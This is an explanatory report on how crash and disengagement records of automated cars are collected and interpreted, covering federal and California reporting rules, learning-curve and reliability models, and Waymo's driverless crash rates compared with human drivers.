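# What crash records of automated cars show about learning from experience

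## How automated-driving crashes are counted and what a learning curve is

An automated car uses cameras and other sensors to track the road and traffic, and a computer steers, brakes and accelerates. In 2014 California began requiring crash reports from companies testing these cars in the state. In 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. A federal order has required companies to report crashes nationwide since 2021. Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rate per mile. Automated cars are therefore among the first AI systems for which the law requires companies to count failures in public places.

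People use crash records to ask whether a fleet crashes less than human drivers do and whether it crashes less than it used to. A fleet could do well on one measure and badly on the other, though people often treat the two questions as one. Both answers depend on what counts as a crash and whose miles are included.

### Supervised miles and driverless miles

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (all driving, everywhere). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, uses the same grades in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the federal reporting order.

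A Level 2 system is driver assistance: it can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged and remains responsible. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take back control on request. A Level 4 system needs nobody on standby as long as it stays within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather. The order defines an "automated driving system" as anything from Level 3 up, which includes today's robotaxis, at Level 4. A prototype meant to become an automated driving system counts as one even while an employee sits behind the wheel.

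When that employee, or the owner of a car with driver assistance, supervises the driving, each mile tests the machine and the person together. If the machine heads for a parked truck and the person brakes in time, no crash enters the record. If the person has stopped paying attention, a crash may be as much the result of that lapse as of the software. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, describes two fatal crashes of Level 2 cars that the National Transportation Safety Board blamed on drivers who relied too heavily on the automation. Nobody in a driverless car can catch the machine's mistakes, though remote staff may help. The same crash rate is therefore a stronger result for a driverless fleet than for a supervised one.

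### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 and has amended it three times, most recently in April 2025. It applies only to the companies named in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026 and include car makers, software developers and fleet operators. Private owners do not have to report. The order is meant to help NHTSA spot defects early. Companies that fail to report risk civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

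A crash on a public road is reportable if the system was running at any time between 30 seconds before impact and the end of the crash. This window allows for handovers between machine and driver, so a crash still counts if the system switches off just before impact. "Crash" covers any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. The company's reporting deadline is counted from when it hears of the crash from any source, whether or not it has checked the account.

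What it must then file depends on the result and on the kind of system:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
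| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report the following month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The $1,000 threshold took effect on 16 June 2025. Until then, operators of automated driving systems had to report contact that caused any damage. Tow-aways used to be reportable for driver assistance as well, according to a supporting statement from the Department of Transportation. NHTSA designed the new limits to filter out cases in which another vehicle bumps a stationary automated car. Such cases may have been numerous. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined reports from 2021 to 2024 and found that the automated car had been standing still before impact in 429 of 736 crashes. A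 chart of monthly reports that spans June 2025 therefore reflects the rule change as well as any change in the driving.

In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA answered fourteen public comments, kept the order in its current form and said it plans to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA does not appear to have amended the order since. Unless it does, the reporting duty ends in April 2028, three years after the present version was issued. Covington calls the 2025 changes modest and points out that the reports still lead to investigations. In May 2026, for example, NHTSA opened one into Avride, a robotaxi developer, after crashes in Texas.

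The files are hard to use for calculating rates and trends, though, because companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was inside its permitted operating conditions, and the written narrative. Redactions to the narrative are the most serious, because it is often the only field that shows who hit whom. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of the narratives, and some companies had blacked out the entire text.

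The records also contain duplicates, because companies file updates and, under the older rules, two companies often had to report the same crash, as General Motors and its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise did. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records and ended with 977 separate incidents. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used files running to August 2026 and went from 3,773 filings to 2,668 incidents, after also removing crashes in parking lots and cases where the automation was not engaged. Jang found a more serious problem in the field that records who was driving. Waymo enters "none" for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Filtering the 2021–2024 crashes for "none" gives 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined.

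A manufacturer may never hear of a crash involving driver assistance, or never learn that the system was on, because most of these cars belong to private owners and many cannot send crash data back to the factory. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that a company with good telemetry may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. The agency expects about 3,700 driver-assistance reports a year and some 5,400 crashes of automated driving systems, although driver assistance is in millions of vehicles. These totals can't be used to judge which technology is safer.

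Companies also don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. Commenters asked NHTSA to require mileage in 2026, but the agency declined, saying that the order is an early-warning tool and was never meant for "apples-to-apples" comparison. NHTSA can still demand mileage during an investigation. Its position is defensible for a defect office, but it means that for most fleets the public has crash counts without the mileage or fleet size needed to calculate crash rates.

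### Crashes per mile and crashed vehicles per mile

A fleet's crash rate is the number of its vehicles involved in crashes of a given severity divided by the miles the fleet drove, usually expressed per million miles. Overlooking that the numerator counts the fleet's vehicles produces an error of nearly a factor of two.

On its safety data page, Waymo uses a hypothetical example to illustrate the error of comparing crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. Two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash and two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes and 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. If an automated car also drives 100 miles and then collides with a vehicle outside its fleet, the other vehicle's miles aren't counted, so the fleet has 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The automated car has crashed as often as each human driver, but its rate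 looks twice as bad when compared with the 0.5 figure.

In 2022, US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Only the second rate is comparable to a fleet's rate, but official summaries tend to list crashes, so the first is easier to find.

Two other measures can mislead about trends. Injured people per mile can fall just because a fleet grows, because more crashes then involve two or more of its cars, which spreads the same injuries over more fleet miles. That would look like learning even if no car had improved. Miles per crash, the inverse of the crash rate, distorts the size of an improvement. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over the same distance, while going from 750,000 to a million, also a gain of 250,000, reduces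 it by only a quarter.

### How bad a crash has to be

Every rate also needs a severity attached to it. The common levels are these:

| Level | What counts |
|---|---|
| Any contact | Any impact with real or alleged damage, however slight |
| Police-reportable | A crash that a reasonable person would have reported to the police |
| Any injury | At least one person hurt, inside or outside the fleet's car |
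| Airbag deployed | An airbag opened in any vehicle, or, on a narrower count, in the fleet's own |
| Serious injury | The police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death |
| Death | At least one person died |

A crash counted at one level does not always count at the levels below it, since an airbag can open when no one is hurt, and a cyclist can break a wrist without an airbag opening.

For the least severe crashes, there is a great deal of data on automated fleets and almost none on human drivers, because people do not report a scratched bumper. Human crash records come mostly from the police, with legal reporting thresholds that vary by state ($300 of damage in Arizona at the time of the institute's study, $1,000 in California and Texas), and drivers fail to report many crashes above those thresholds too. Teoh and colleagues tried to close this gap by reading each narrative and judging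 whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the expensive sensors and company branding. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes. The judgement is subjective, but it was related to actual police involvement, which the files mentioned in 68% of the "yes" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. When Jang had a language model apply a similar test to a comparable set of reports, the share was 26.8%. Since two careful readings can differ this much, small differences in police-reportable rates should be treated with caution.

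Researchers like to count airbag deployments because doing so requires no such judgement. Injury counts are harder to interpret because driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. In the institute's study, Waymo's driverless cars had no occupants in 31 of their 64 possibly police-reportable crashes. Tow-aways are an even worse measure. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was, probably because operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even after a light impact.

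More severe crashes are more clearly defined but rarer. On non-freeway roads in the four urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles, including 1.49 in crashes with a nonfatal injury and about 0.02 in fatal crashes. That is about one fatal involvement per 45 million miles, so an automated fleet could drive that far without a fatal crash and still be no safer than human drivers in the same areas.

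### Turning a small count into a range

Suppose a fleet has 4 serious crashes in 10 million miles, an observed rate of 0.4 per million miles. If it drove those miles again with the same cars and skill, it might have 2 crashes or 7. The standard way to account for this chance variation is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when crashes happen independently at a steady underlying rate. If the expected number of crashes is λ, the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!.

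To find the interval, we work backwards from the count of 4 to the values of λ that could plausibly have produced it. The lower limit is 1.09, the λ at which a count of 4 or more has a 2.5% chance. The upper limit is 10.24, the λ at which a count of 4 or fewer has a 2.5% chance. Dividing both by the 10 million miles gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 1.02 crashes per million miles, a ninefold spread. With 40 crashes in 100 million miles, the observed rate would still be 0.4, but the interval would narrow to 0.29 to 0.54. After no crashes in 10 million miles, the true rate could still be above zero, and the upper limit would be 0.37.

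The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group. Waymo shows that once the human data in a comparison cover more than about 100 million miles, adding billions more barely changes the interval. Estimates for rare crash types remain imprecise for the same reason. Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, and their interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate ran from 0.38 to 3.69.

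The calculation accounts only for chance, not for missing reports or misread narratives. It also assumes that crashes are independent. Cars running identical software can fail together, and in that case the range should be wider than the formula gives.

### The learning curve

A learning curve describes how a rate falls as experience builds up. The usual form is

rate = a × (cumulative miles)^(−b)

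With miles counted in millions, *a* is the rate when the fleet reaches its first million and *b* sets how fast the rate declines. Doubling the miles multiplies the rate by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. The rate stays the same as miles accumulate if *b* is zero, and rises if *b* is negative.

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has a rate of 4 crashed vehicles per million miles when it has driven one million miles, and a *b* of 0.32. Since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8, each doubling of miles cuts the rate by 20%. The rate falls to 3.2 at 2 million miles, 2.56 at 4 million and 2.05 at 8 million. Halving it takes a little more than three doublings, or nearly nine times the miles. Each doubling requires twice as many extra miles as the one before, from one million for the first to 64 million for the seventh. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −*b*,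 and researchers usually fit it in this form.

The formula gives the current crash rate. Companies often publish a lifetime rate instead, which is all crashes to date divided by all miles to date. If a fleet is learning, its lifetime rate is higher than its current rate. Adding up the crashes along the curve gives a lifetime rate of a × (cumulative miles)^(−b) / (1 − b), which for the invented fleet is about 47% above the current rate.

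The level of a fleet's crash rate doesn't show whether the fleet is learning; the slope does. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that has held steady at 1 since its launch is much safer than human drivers but shows no learning. A fleet that has come down from 16 to 8 is learning fast but still crashes twice as often as they do. Judging the level requires a human baseline, which unreported crashes make hard to establish. Judging the slope requires no human data, but crashes must be counted the same way each year and on similar roads. The 2025 threshold changed how minor crashes are counted, and when a fleet keeps moving into new cities, its roads may not stay similar.

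Estimating the slope of a learning curve also takes far more crashes than estimating a crash rate. If a fleet has 100 crashes in one stretch of 50 million miles and 80 in the next, its crashes have fallen by 20%, but chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. The slope also depends on which miles count as experience. Suppose a fleet drove 20 million supervised miles before its first driverless one. Going from 1 million to 2 million driverless miles doubles its experience if only driverless miles count. If supervised miles count too, the total rises from 21 million to 22 million, less than a tenth of a doubling, so the same fall in crashes implies a far steeper curve.

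## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

The longest public data series on automated cars records disengagements rather than crashes. From 2014 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing these cars on the state's roads to report each year how far they drove in automated mode and how often a failure or safety concern ended it. Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by 96% between its first report and its 2020 report, and researchers fitted curves to the decline, but the rate nearly quadrupled in 2021.

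### What a company had to count

State regulations defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode when the technology had failed or when safe operation required the safety monitor at the wheel to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". For a car with nobody at the wheel, the second condition was that the automation had to be shut down for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. This definition is given in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

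A sensor fault shows up in the logs, but whether safety required a takeover depends on what would have happened without it. Each company judged this for itself, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) noted that "different teams report different things". For example, if a safety monitor brakes because a cyclist is drifting towards the car, and engineers later conclude that the software would have braked in time, the company has grounds for leaving the event out of its report.

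Even the DMV has described the old reporting rule in two ways. The regulation covered only failures and takeovers that safety required, but the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes it as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

Companies reported disengagements differently from the start. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues studied the first two rounds of reports in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018) and found that Bosch and Cruise had labelled all their disengagements as planned tests. Volkswagen listed only those the car had initiated, and one of its entries gave the driver's reaction time as nearly four hours. In Waymo's reports, the car had initiated about half of the disengagements and the driver the rest.

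*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) lists one disengagement every 2.4 miles for Toyota, every 26 for Mercedes and every 29,945 for Waymo in 2020. Waymo's cars were very likely better than Toyota's, but much of the more than 12,000-fold gap was probably due to differences in what each company was testing and what it chose to count as a disengagement.

### Waymo's figures, 2015 to 2025

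When its disengagement rate halved in 2018, Waymo (2019) wrote that the lower rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. But two years later, after its best result, the company wrote on Twitter that the rate in any year "simply can't be predictive of real world performance" (quoted in Crowe).

The next report supported this. Waymo attributed the 2021 jump in disengagements to the introduction of a new vehicle, according to an article on the news site techyes. Even so, *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022), a review of the 2021 data by the market research firm IDTechEx, treated miles per disengagement as a proxy for system safety and an important factor in forecasting when the technology would arrive.

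The figures for later years come from Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness*, which includes an IDTechEx analysis of the 2023 data, and from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a release by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Reporting years run from December to November, except that the first report starts in September 2014.

| Reporting year | Waymo's test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Source |
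|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (first report) | 424,332 | 341 | 1,244 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 123 | 5,170 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 63 | 5,595 | Waymo |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 | Waymo |
| 2019 | over 1.4 million | about 110 | 13,219 | Crowe |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | Crowe |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 | techyes |
| 2023 | 3.7 million | 212 | 17,311 | Edge AI and Vision Alliance |
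| 2025 | 3.3 million | 174 | 19,234 | Consumer Watchdog |

The table omits 2022 and 2024. Consumer Watchdog reports that Waymo's 2024 figure was worse than its 2025 one.

Through 2020, Waymo's record looks like a steep learning curve, in which its disengagement rate fell by more than half each time its California test miles doubled. Extending that trend to 2021 gives 40,000 to 50,000 miles per disengagement, depending on whether each year's rate is plotted at the middle or the end of that year's mileage. The actual figure was about 7,900. Even at the 2020 rate, Waymo would have had about 77 disengagements in 2021, but it had 292, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

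In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times Waymo's figure. Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber, drove 646, down from 2,044 the year before. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so its underlying figure could be between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles, but even the low end of that range is twice Waymo's figure. Ranking the companies by this measure would put Zoox well ahead of Waymo, which had driven 61.5 million miles in California since 2023, most of them outside the test programme.

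### Attempts to fit a curve

Software engineers have long used reliability-growth models, which describe how failures become rarer as testers find and fix faults. The California reports let outsiders try these models on automated cars.

Banerjee and colleagues used the reports from September 2014 to November 2016, which recorded 5,328 disengagements in 1.1 million miles. They plotted each car's disengagements per mile against its cumulative miles on logarithmic scales and fitted straight lines. The correlation was −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. This is weaker evidence of learning than it appears, because the calculation pooled eight manufacturers, and Waymo had both the lowest rates and more than 90% of the miles. Some of the slope must therefore come from differences between companies rather than from improvement within any of them.

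The study also fitted a line for each manufacturer and found that most were improving. It concluded that Waymo, after a million miles, was still in a "burn-in" phase, the early period in which new faults keep appearing. The study made no numerical forecast. The downward trend it found in Waymo's rate continued for another four years and then reversed.

Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, did test a forecast. He took monthly totals for Waymo and Cruise through 2017 and fitted two standard models. The better one, the Musa-Okumoto model, assumes that each failure leads to a repair that lowers the failure rate by a constant proportion:

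rate = λ₀ × e^(−θ × disengagements so far)

Here λ₀ is the rate at the start and θ sets how much each repair helps. Working this through in terms of distance gives a simple result:

miles per disengagement = 1/λ₀ + θ × (cumulative miles)

The distance between disengagements grows linearly with the total miles the fleet has driven. After enough miles, the starting distance hardly matters and each doubling of total miles halves the disengagement rate, so *b* in the learning-curve formula is 1.

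Merkel fitted this model to the first two-thirds of the months and compared its predictions with the remaining third. The model predicted somewhat fewer disengagements than Waymo later had and somewhat more than Cruise had, with wide confidence intervals. The Gompertz model, in which failures accumulate slowly, then quickly, then level off, did not produce a plausible fit from the partial data.

The Musa-Okumoto model was less accurate over a longer period. In the model, miles per disengagement can rise no faster than cumulative miles, so a projection from Waymo's 2017 figure reaches at most about 20,000 in 2020 and 27,000 in 2021. Waymo's actual figure was about 50% above that maximum in 2020 and less than a third of it in 2021.

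Merkel had pointed out a likely source of trouble in the model, its use of California miles to measure all testing. Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which required no disengagement reports, and was also learning from simulation. In 2018 it drove six million miles nationwide, only 1.2 million of them in California. Its disengagement rate halved that year, while its California miles slightly less than doubled and its national total grew by about one and a third doublings.

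Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, had better data, because from December 2017 companies reported the date of each disengagement. They analysed two years of reports from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Pony AI, a robotaxi developer, covering 479 disengagements among 482 vehicles. In their model, each vehicle's chance of a disengagement on a given day is its mileage that day multiplied by a rate that changes with the date. They tried three standard curves for that rate and one with no fixed shape.

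The Gompertz curve fit Waymo and Cruise best. Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles over the two years, and Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, although all its early events came from two vehicles that drove very little. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6. Hong and colleagues did not project the curves forward, but this can be done with their published parameters. The Waymo curve gives about 25,000 miles per disengagement for 2020, close to the actual 29,945. For 2021 it gives about 55,000, about seven times the actual figure.

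Even the decline within those two years is less certain than it seemed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) models each company's monthly total of the same events. Waymo's rate fell by an estimated 2.1% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected under a Poisson distribution, perhaps because disengagements came in clusters or the routes changed. After correcting for this extra variation, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%. The data still show declines at Cruise (7% a month) and Pony AI (14%) after the same correction. For Waymo, Pan and colleagues recommend continued monitoring rather than a claim of progress.

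All of these studies used data from before the break in 2021. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, covered the break. They looked at Waymo vehicles that entered testing between April 2019 and November 2022 and separated disengagements by cause. A power law, the form of the learning curve, fitted the software-related disengagements so poorly that they ruled out using it for forecasts. Those disengagements became more frequent at first and fell sharply after about six months.

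All the software-related events happened between January 2021 and April 2022, and all but one of the cars involved had started work in December 2020 or later. That timing supports Waymo's explanation that a new vehicle caused the jump. By contrast, disengagements in which the sensors or perception software failed to detect something accurately showed no lasting improvement over time, and they became more common per mile at high mileages. A single curve for all disengagements hides this difference. Jäger and colleagues did not know which software version was behind each event, so they had to assume that the cars they grouped together were running the same version.

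### Why the number misled

Even a good model of disengagements would predict a number that companies could change without changing their cars' safety. The simplest way was to drive somewhere easier. In 2017 Cruise's parent, General Motors, reported 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles against Waymo's 0.18, and Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, stressed that its cars were testing in dense urban areas, according to Claims Journal (2018). Waymo similarly said that it sought out difficult places as it grew, and that disengagements there were "actually a good thing" because they exposed problems to fix. A company that kept to familiar streets would have reported fewer disengagements per mile but learned less from its testing.

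Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat this as a flaw in how people use the reports rather than in the reports themselves. The DMV collected the reports to follow each company's testing. A rate that mixes the quality of a system with the difficulty of its routes can serve that purpose, but it cannot be used to rank companies. The DMV gave the same warning in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), when it released the final set.

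The disengagement rate also depends on the safety monitor's behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues found that monitors' reaction times tended to lengthen as fleets accumulated miles, although the correlation was weak. If people who trust a system more also intervene less, some of the fall in disengagements is due to that trust rather than to improvements in the system. Merkel suggested that companies might also lower the rate deliberately, by telling their drivers to intervene less in marginal situations, if a regulator made it a condition for approval.

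The early crash counts give some reason to doubt that safety was improving as fast as the disengagement rate. Between Waymo's first and second reports, its disengagement rate fell by three-quarters. Over the same two periods, its accidents went from 9 to 16, or from 21 to 25 per million miles, according to figures that Banerjee and colleagues collected. These counts are too small to establish a rise, but if the crash rate had fallen as much as the disengagement rate, there would have been only about three accidents in the second period. Merkel answers that other drivers cause many of these crashes, and that safety monitors had probably prevented many that the software would have caused. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that the disengagement rate and the crash rate of a supervised fleet measure different things.

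The largest omission came later, when Waymo received a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Companies had to report disengagements only for driving under a testing permit, so Waymo's service miles stopped counting. The reports then covered only the driving Waymo was still testing, not the rides it was confident enough to sell. This largely explains how Waymo's figure could be worse in 2025 than in 2020. In 2021 the company had not yet begun testing without a safety monitor in California, and by September 2025 its cars were making over a million passenger trips a month there, though the safety of those trips has to be judged from Waymo's crash rates.

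In 2023, Cruise reported no disengagements in 580,000 miles with safety monitors on board, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance. In October of that year, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV withdrew its driverless permits.

### What the reports were good for

The figure was still useful. In February 2020 it was the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public (Claims Journal, 2020), because the federal crash-reporting order did not yet exist. Disengagements were also far more common than crashes, which makes a trend visible much sooner. Waymo's first report contained 341 disengagements and 9 accidents.

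Merkel mainly argues that a company cannot remove the safety monitor until takeovers are very rare, whatever the reason for each one. He says customers will not accept a car that keeps getting into situations they would consider too risky, even if some of the monitors were overcautious. He also thinks it plausible that the rate of takeovers follows the rate of crashes that would have happened without a monitor. Nobody can observe those crashes, so the reports can't confirm this.

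The numbers did roughly separate the leaders from the rest. Waymo and Cruise topped the 2020 list, and both went on to carry passengers in San Francisco without a driver. The Chinese company AutoX came third with 20,367 miles per disengagement, but that figure came from only two disengagements in 40,734 miles and is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 5,600 to 168,000. Readers could tell from the reports that a company needing help every few miles was not ready for driverless service, but not whether one needing help every 30,000 miles was ready, or whether it was ahead of another at 20,000.

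### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new regulations that end disengagement reporting, with some provisions taking effect later. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies and other commenters had asked for a narrower measure, arguing that the duty to log routine deactivations was a burden and obscured the events that mattered. These are the main replacements:

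| Measure | What a company must report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A safety monitor takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing with a safety monitor, and deployment |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot go on until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and deployment |
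| Hard braking | Braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that cuts speed by 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) or more, where the limit is at least 35 mph | Testing only |
| Mileage | Miles driven | Testing and deployment |

Companies with either kind of permit must also send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format. This requirement continues even if the federal government drops its own, so California would still receive the reports if the Standing General Order expired in 2028.

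The mileage requirement closes the largest gap in the old series, because it covers commercial service as well as testing. Companies must also now report immobilized cars. The DMV previously learned of these from social media and the news, including the cars that stopped during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Each report must include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether any of the company's other cars stopped at the same time, according to the California State Assembly paper.

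The system-failure measure still leaves room for judgement. The definition requires a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. If every component works but the software misjudges a pedestrian's path and the safety monitor brakes, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Under the old definition, it would have had to report that takeover if safety required it. Hard braking is less open to dispute because the car's instruments record whether an event crossed the threshold. But the 35 mph limit excludes slower city streets, and the requirement ends when a company moves from testing to deployment.

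## Waymo's driverless fleet: crashes, injuries and deaths

California's disengagement reports left out commercial trips with nobody at the wheel, and those trips have since produced the largest published crash record of any driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in about 182 crashes that injured someone. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,023 such crashes. It is much harder to show that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes, because human drivers would have been in only about six over that distance.

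### Growth of the fleet

Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020. In 2024 it drove 20.9 million there, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5 million in Los Angeles, according to company figures that Teoh and colleagues used. The running total was 7.14 million miles in October 2023, the cut-off for *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early company study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It reached about 50 million at the end of 2024.

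Growth then sped up. Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles by June 2025, according to the technology newsletter Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, and 127 million by that September, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo (2026) announced more than 170 million in March 2026, and the total reached 220.6 million by the end of that month. The cars drove another 51 million miles between April and June 2026, about as many as in all the years through 2024. More than half of the 271.3 million miles date from after September 2025, so lifetime averages mostly reflect recent cars and software.

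Waymo (2026) released the June figures on 24 September, and no newer ones had appeared by late November. In this table, each pair gives Waymo's crashed vehicles per million miles, followed by the human baseline:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Any injury | Airbag in any vehicle | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.30 / 1.32 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.32 / 1.93 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
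| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.28 / 1.23 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 2.32 | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.23 / 2.77 | 0.00 / 0.22 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.29 / 1.61 | 0.01 / 0.21 |

The comparison covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. The street results don't necessarily apply to freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene.

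### What the rates amount to

Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than the baseline implies, a reduction of 82%. Crashes in which any airbag opened were also 82% below the baseline, with about 80 against an expected 437. Three crashes caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the expected 58. That count is small, but it is compatible with a true average of at most 8.8, which would still be 85% below the baseline.

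Each of these reductions depends on a human baseline that Waymo built from police records. Waymo raised it to account for unreported injury crashes and weighted it towards the districts where its cars drive most. All of these choices are open to dispute. Differences in the baseline also explain most of the differences between cities. Waymo's injury rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix because San Francisco's human rate is more than three times as high.

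Some of the reduction in injuries comes from crashes in which the Waymo was empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 25 of 31 police-reportable crashes of empty Waymos caused only property damage, compared with 18 of 33 for occupied ones. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is just as large. This makes it unlikely that empty cars account for most of the gap in injuries, though it doesn't rule out that they account for some of it.

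The count of three serious crashes may be too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report that grades someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. The city rates imply that two of the three crashes happened in the San Francisco area and one around Phoenix, but at least two crashes around Phoenix might qualify. A motorcyclist died in Tempe in September 2025 after running into a Waymo, and in June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that had stopped at a red light in Scottsdale. Waymo described the SUV driver's injuries as serious in its federal report on the Scottsdale crash, which is reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Perhaps the police graded them lower, their report came too late, or the Waymo had an employee at the wheel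 and so fell outside the driverless count. Even if the true number were six, the reduction would still be 90%.

Teoh and colleagues, who work for an institute funded by insurers, reached a similar result by counting only Waymo's police-reportable crashes, without adjusting the human count upward. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

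Teoh and colleagues' results varied more by city, with crash rate reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate, based on two crashes, was 3% higher than the human rate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in new cities or for other companies.

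### Which crashes the cars avoid

The overall reduction hides large differences between types of crash. These are the injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles, for the main types:

| Type of crash | Human baseline | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
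| Sideswipe or lane change | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
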